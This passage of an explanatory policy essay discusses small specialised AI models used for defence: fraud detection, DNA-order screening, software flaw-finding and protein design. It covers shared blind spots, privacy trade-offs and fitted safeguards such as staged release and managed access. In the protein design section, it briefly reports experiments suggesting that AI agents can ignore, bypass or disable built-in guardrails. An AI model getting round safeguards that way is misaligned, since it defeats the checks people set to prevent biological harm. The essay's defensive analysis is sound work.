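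Models can share a blind spot even if different companies sell them. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, though they have little evidence from real use. In biology, Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models it examined were adapted from other models, 58 of them from the ESM-2 family. Two DNA-screening companies that both adapted ESM-2 might miss the same sequences.

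This makes the shared service for small banks and councils a trade-off, though for everyday fraud the recent examples it provides probably matter more than the risk of a common blind spot. To limit the damage from such a blind spot, the service could train two quite different models on the pooled examples and give each to half of its members. If an attack got past one model, members using the other might notice it and warn the rest.

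#### Monitoring and privacy

Detectors often work better when they have more information about the people they protect. A fraud model learns from purchases that can reveal an illness, a religion or an affair. The phishing filters that Al Barwani and colleagues tested improved when they could use a person's past email. A DNA-order screener receives orders that show what a drug company is working on before the company announces it.

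Small models reduce the privacy risk when an organization can run them on its own machines, since the data stay where they already were. Pooling data from many organizations to detect fraud brings the risk back, and creates a large collection that criminals would want to steal and a government could use for other purposes. Buterin's condition that defense shouldn't strengthen central authorities counts against pooling, even if it catches more fraud. Wastewater monitoring is much less intrusive because a sample from a million people reveals very little about any one of them, though a sample from a single building would reveal more.

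### Safeguards that fit each model

A fraud classifier needs protection against failure more than against theft. The bank should keep its thresholds secret, retrain the model often, check a sample of approved payments and have a plan for days when the model is unavailable. It should also limit how long it keeps customers' records and who can search them.

A supplier that uses a DNA-order screener should keep logs and watch for customers who repeatedly submit slightly altered versions of a rejected order. People with biological training should review ambiguous matches. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening tools can also catch some sequences that customers have split into fragments.

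The developer of a small flaw-finding model has to make the most important decision before release, because nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers widen access to a model in stages, as evidence of its safety accumulates. The developer could compare the model with the best open-weight models on the same programs. If it finds nothing new and isn't much cheaper to run, publishing it adds little risk. If it finds flaws that the others miss, the developer could first give it to the people who maintain the affected software and wait until they have fixed those flaws.

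Protein design models need the most varied treatment. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* distinguishes guardrails built into a model from managed access, in which the developer decides who may use the model and how. Built-in guardrails may not be enough. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that AI agents can ignore, bypass or disable them, and it recommends extra authorization, logging and human review for the riskiest work. The framework in NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* matches access to each tool's risk and includes checks that users are legitimate. This would spare strict controls for the many academic groups whose models pose little danger.

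Managed access comes too late for the eight red-rated tools that are already open source, but wider screening of DNA orders could still stop some people from making molecules designed with them.
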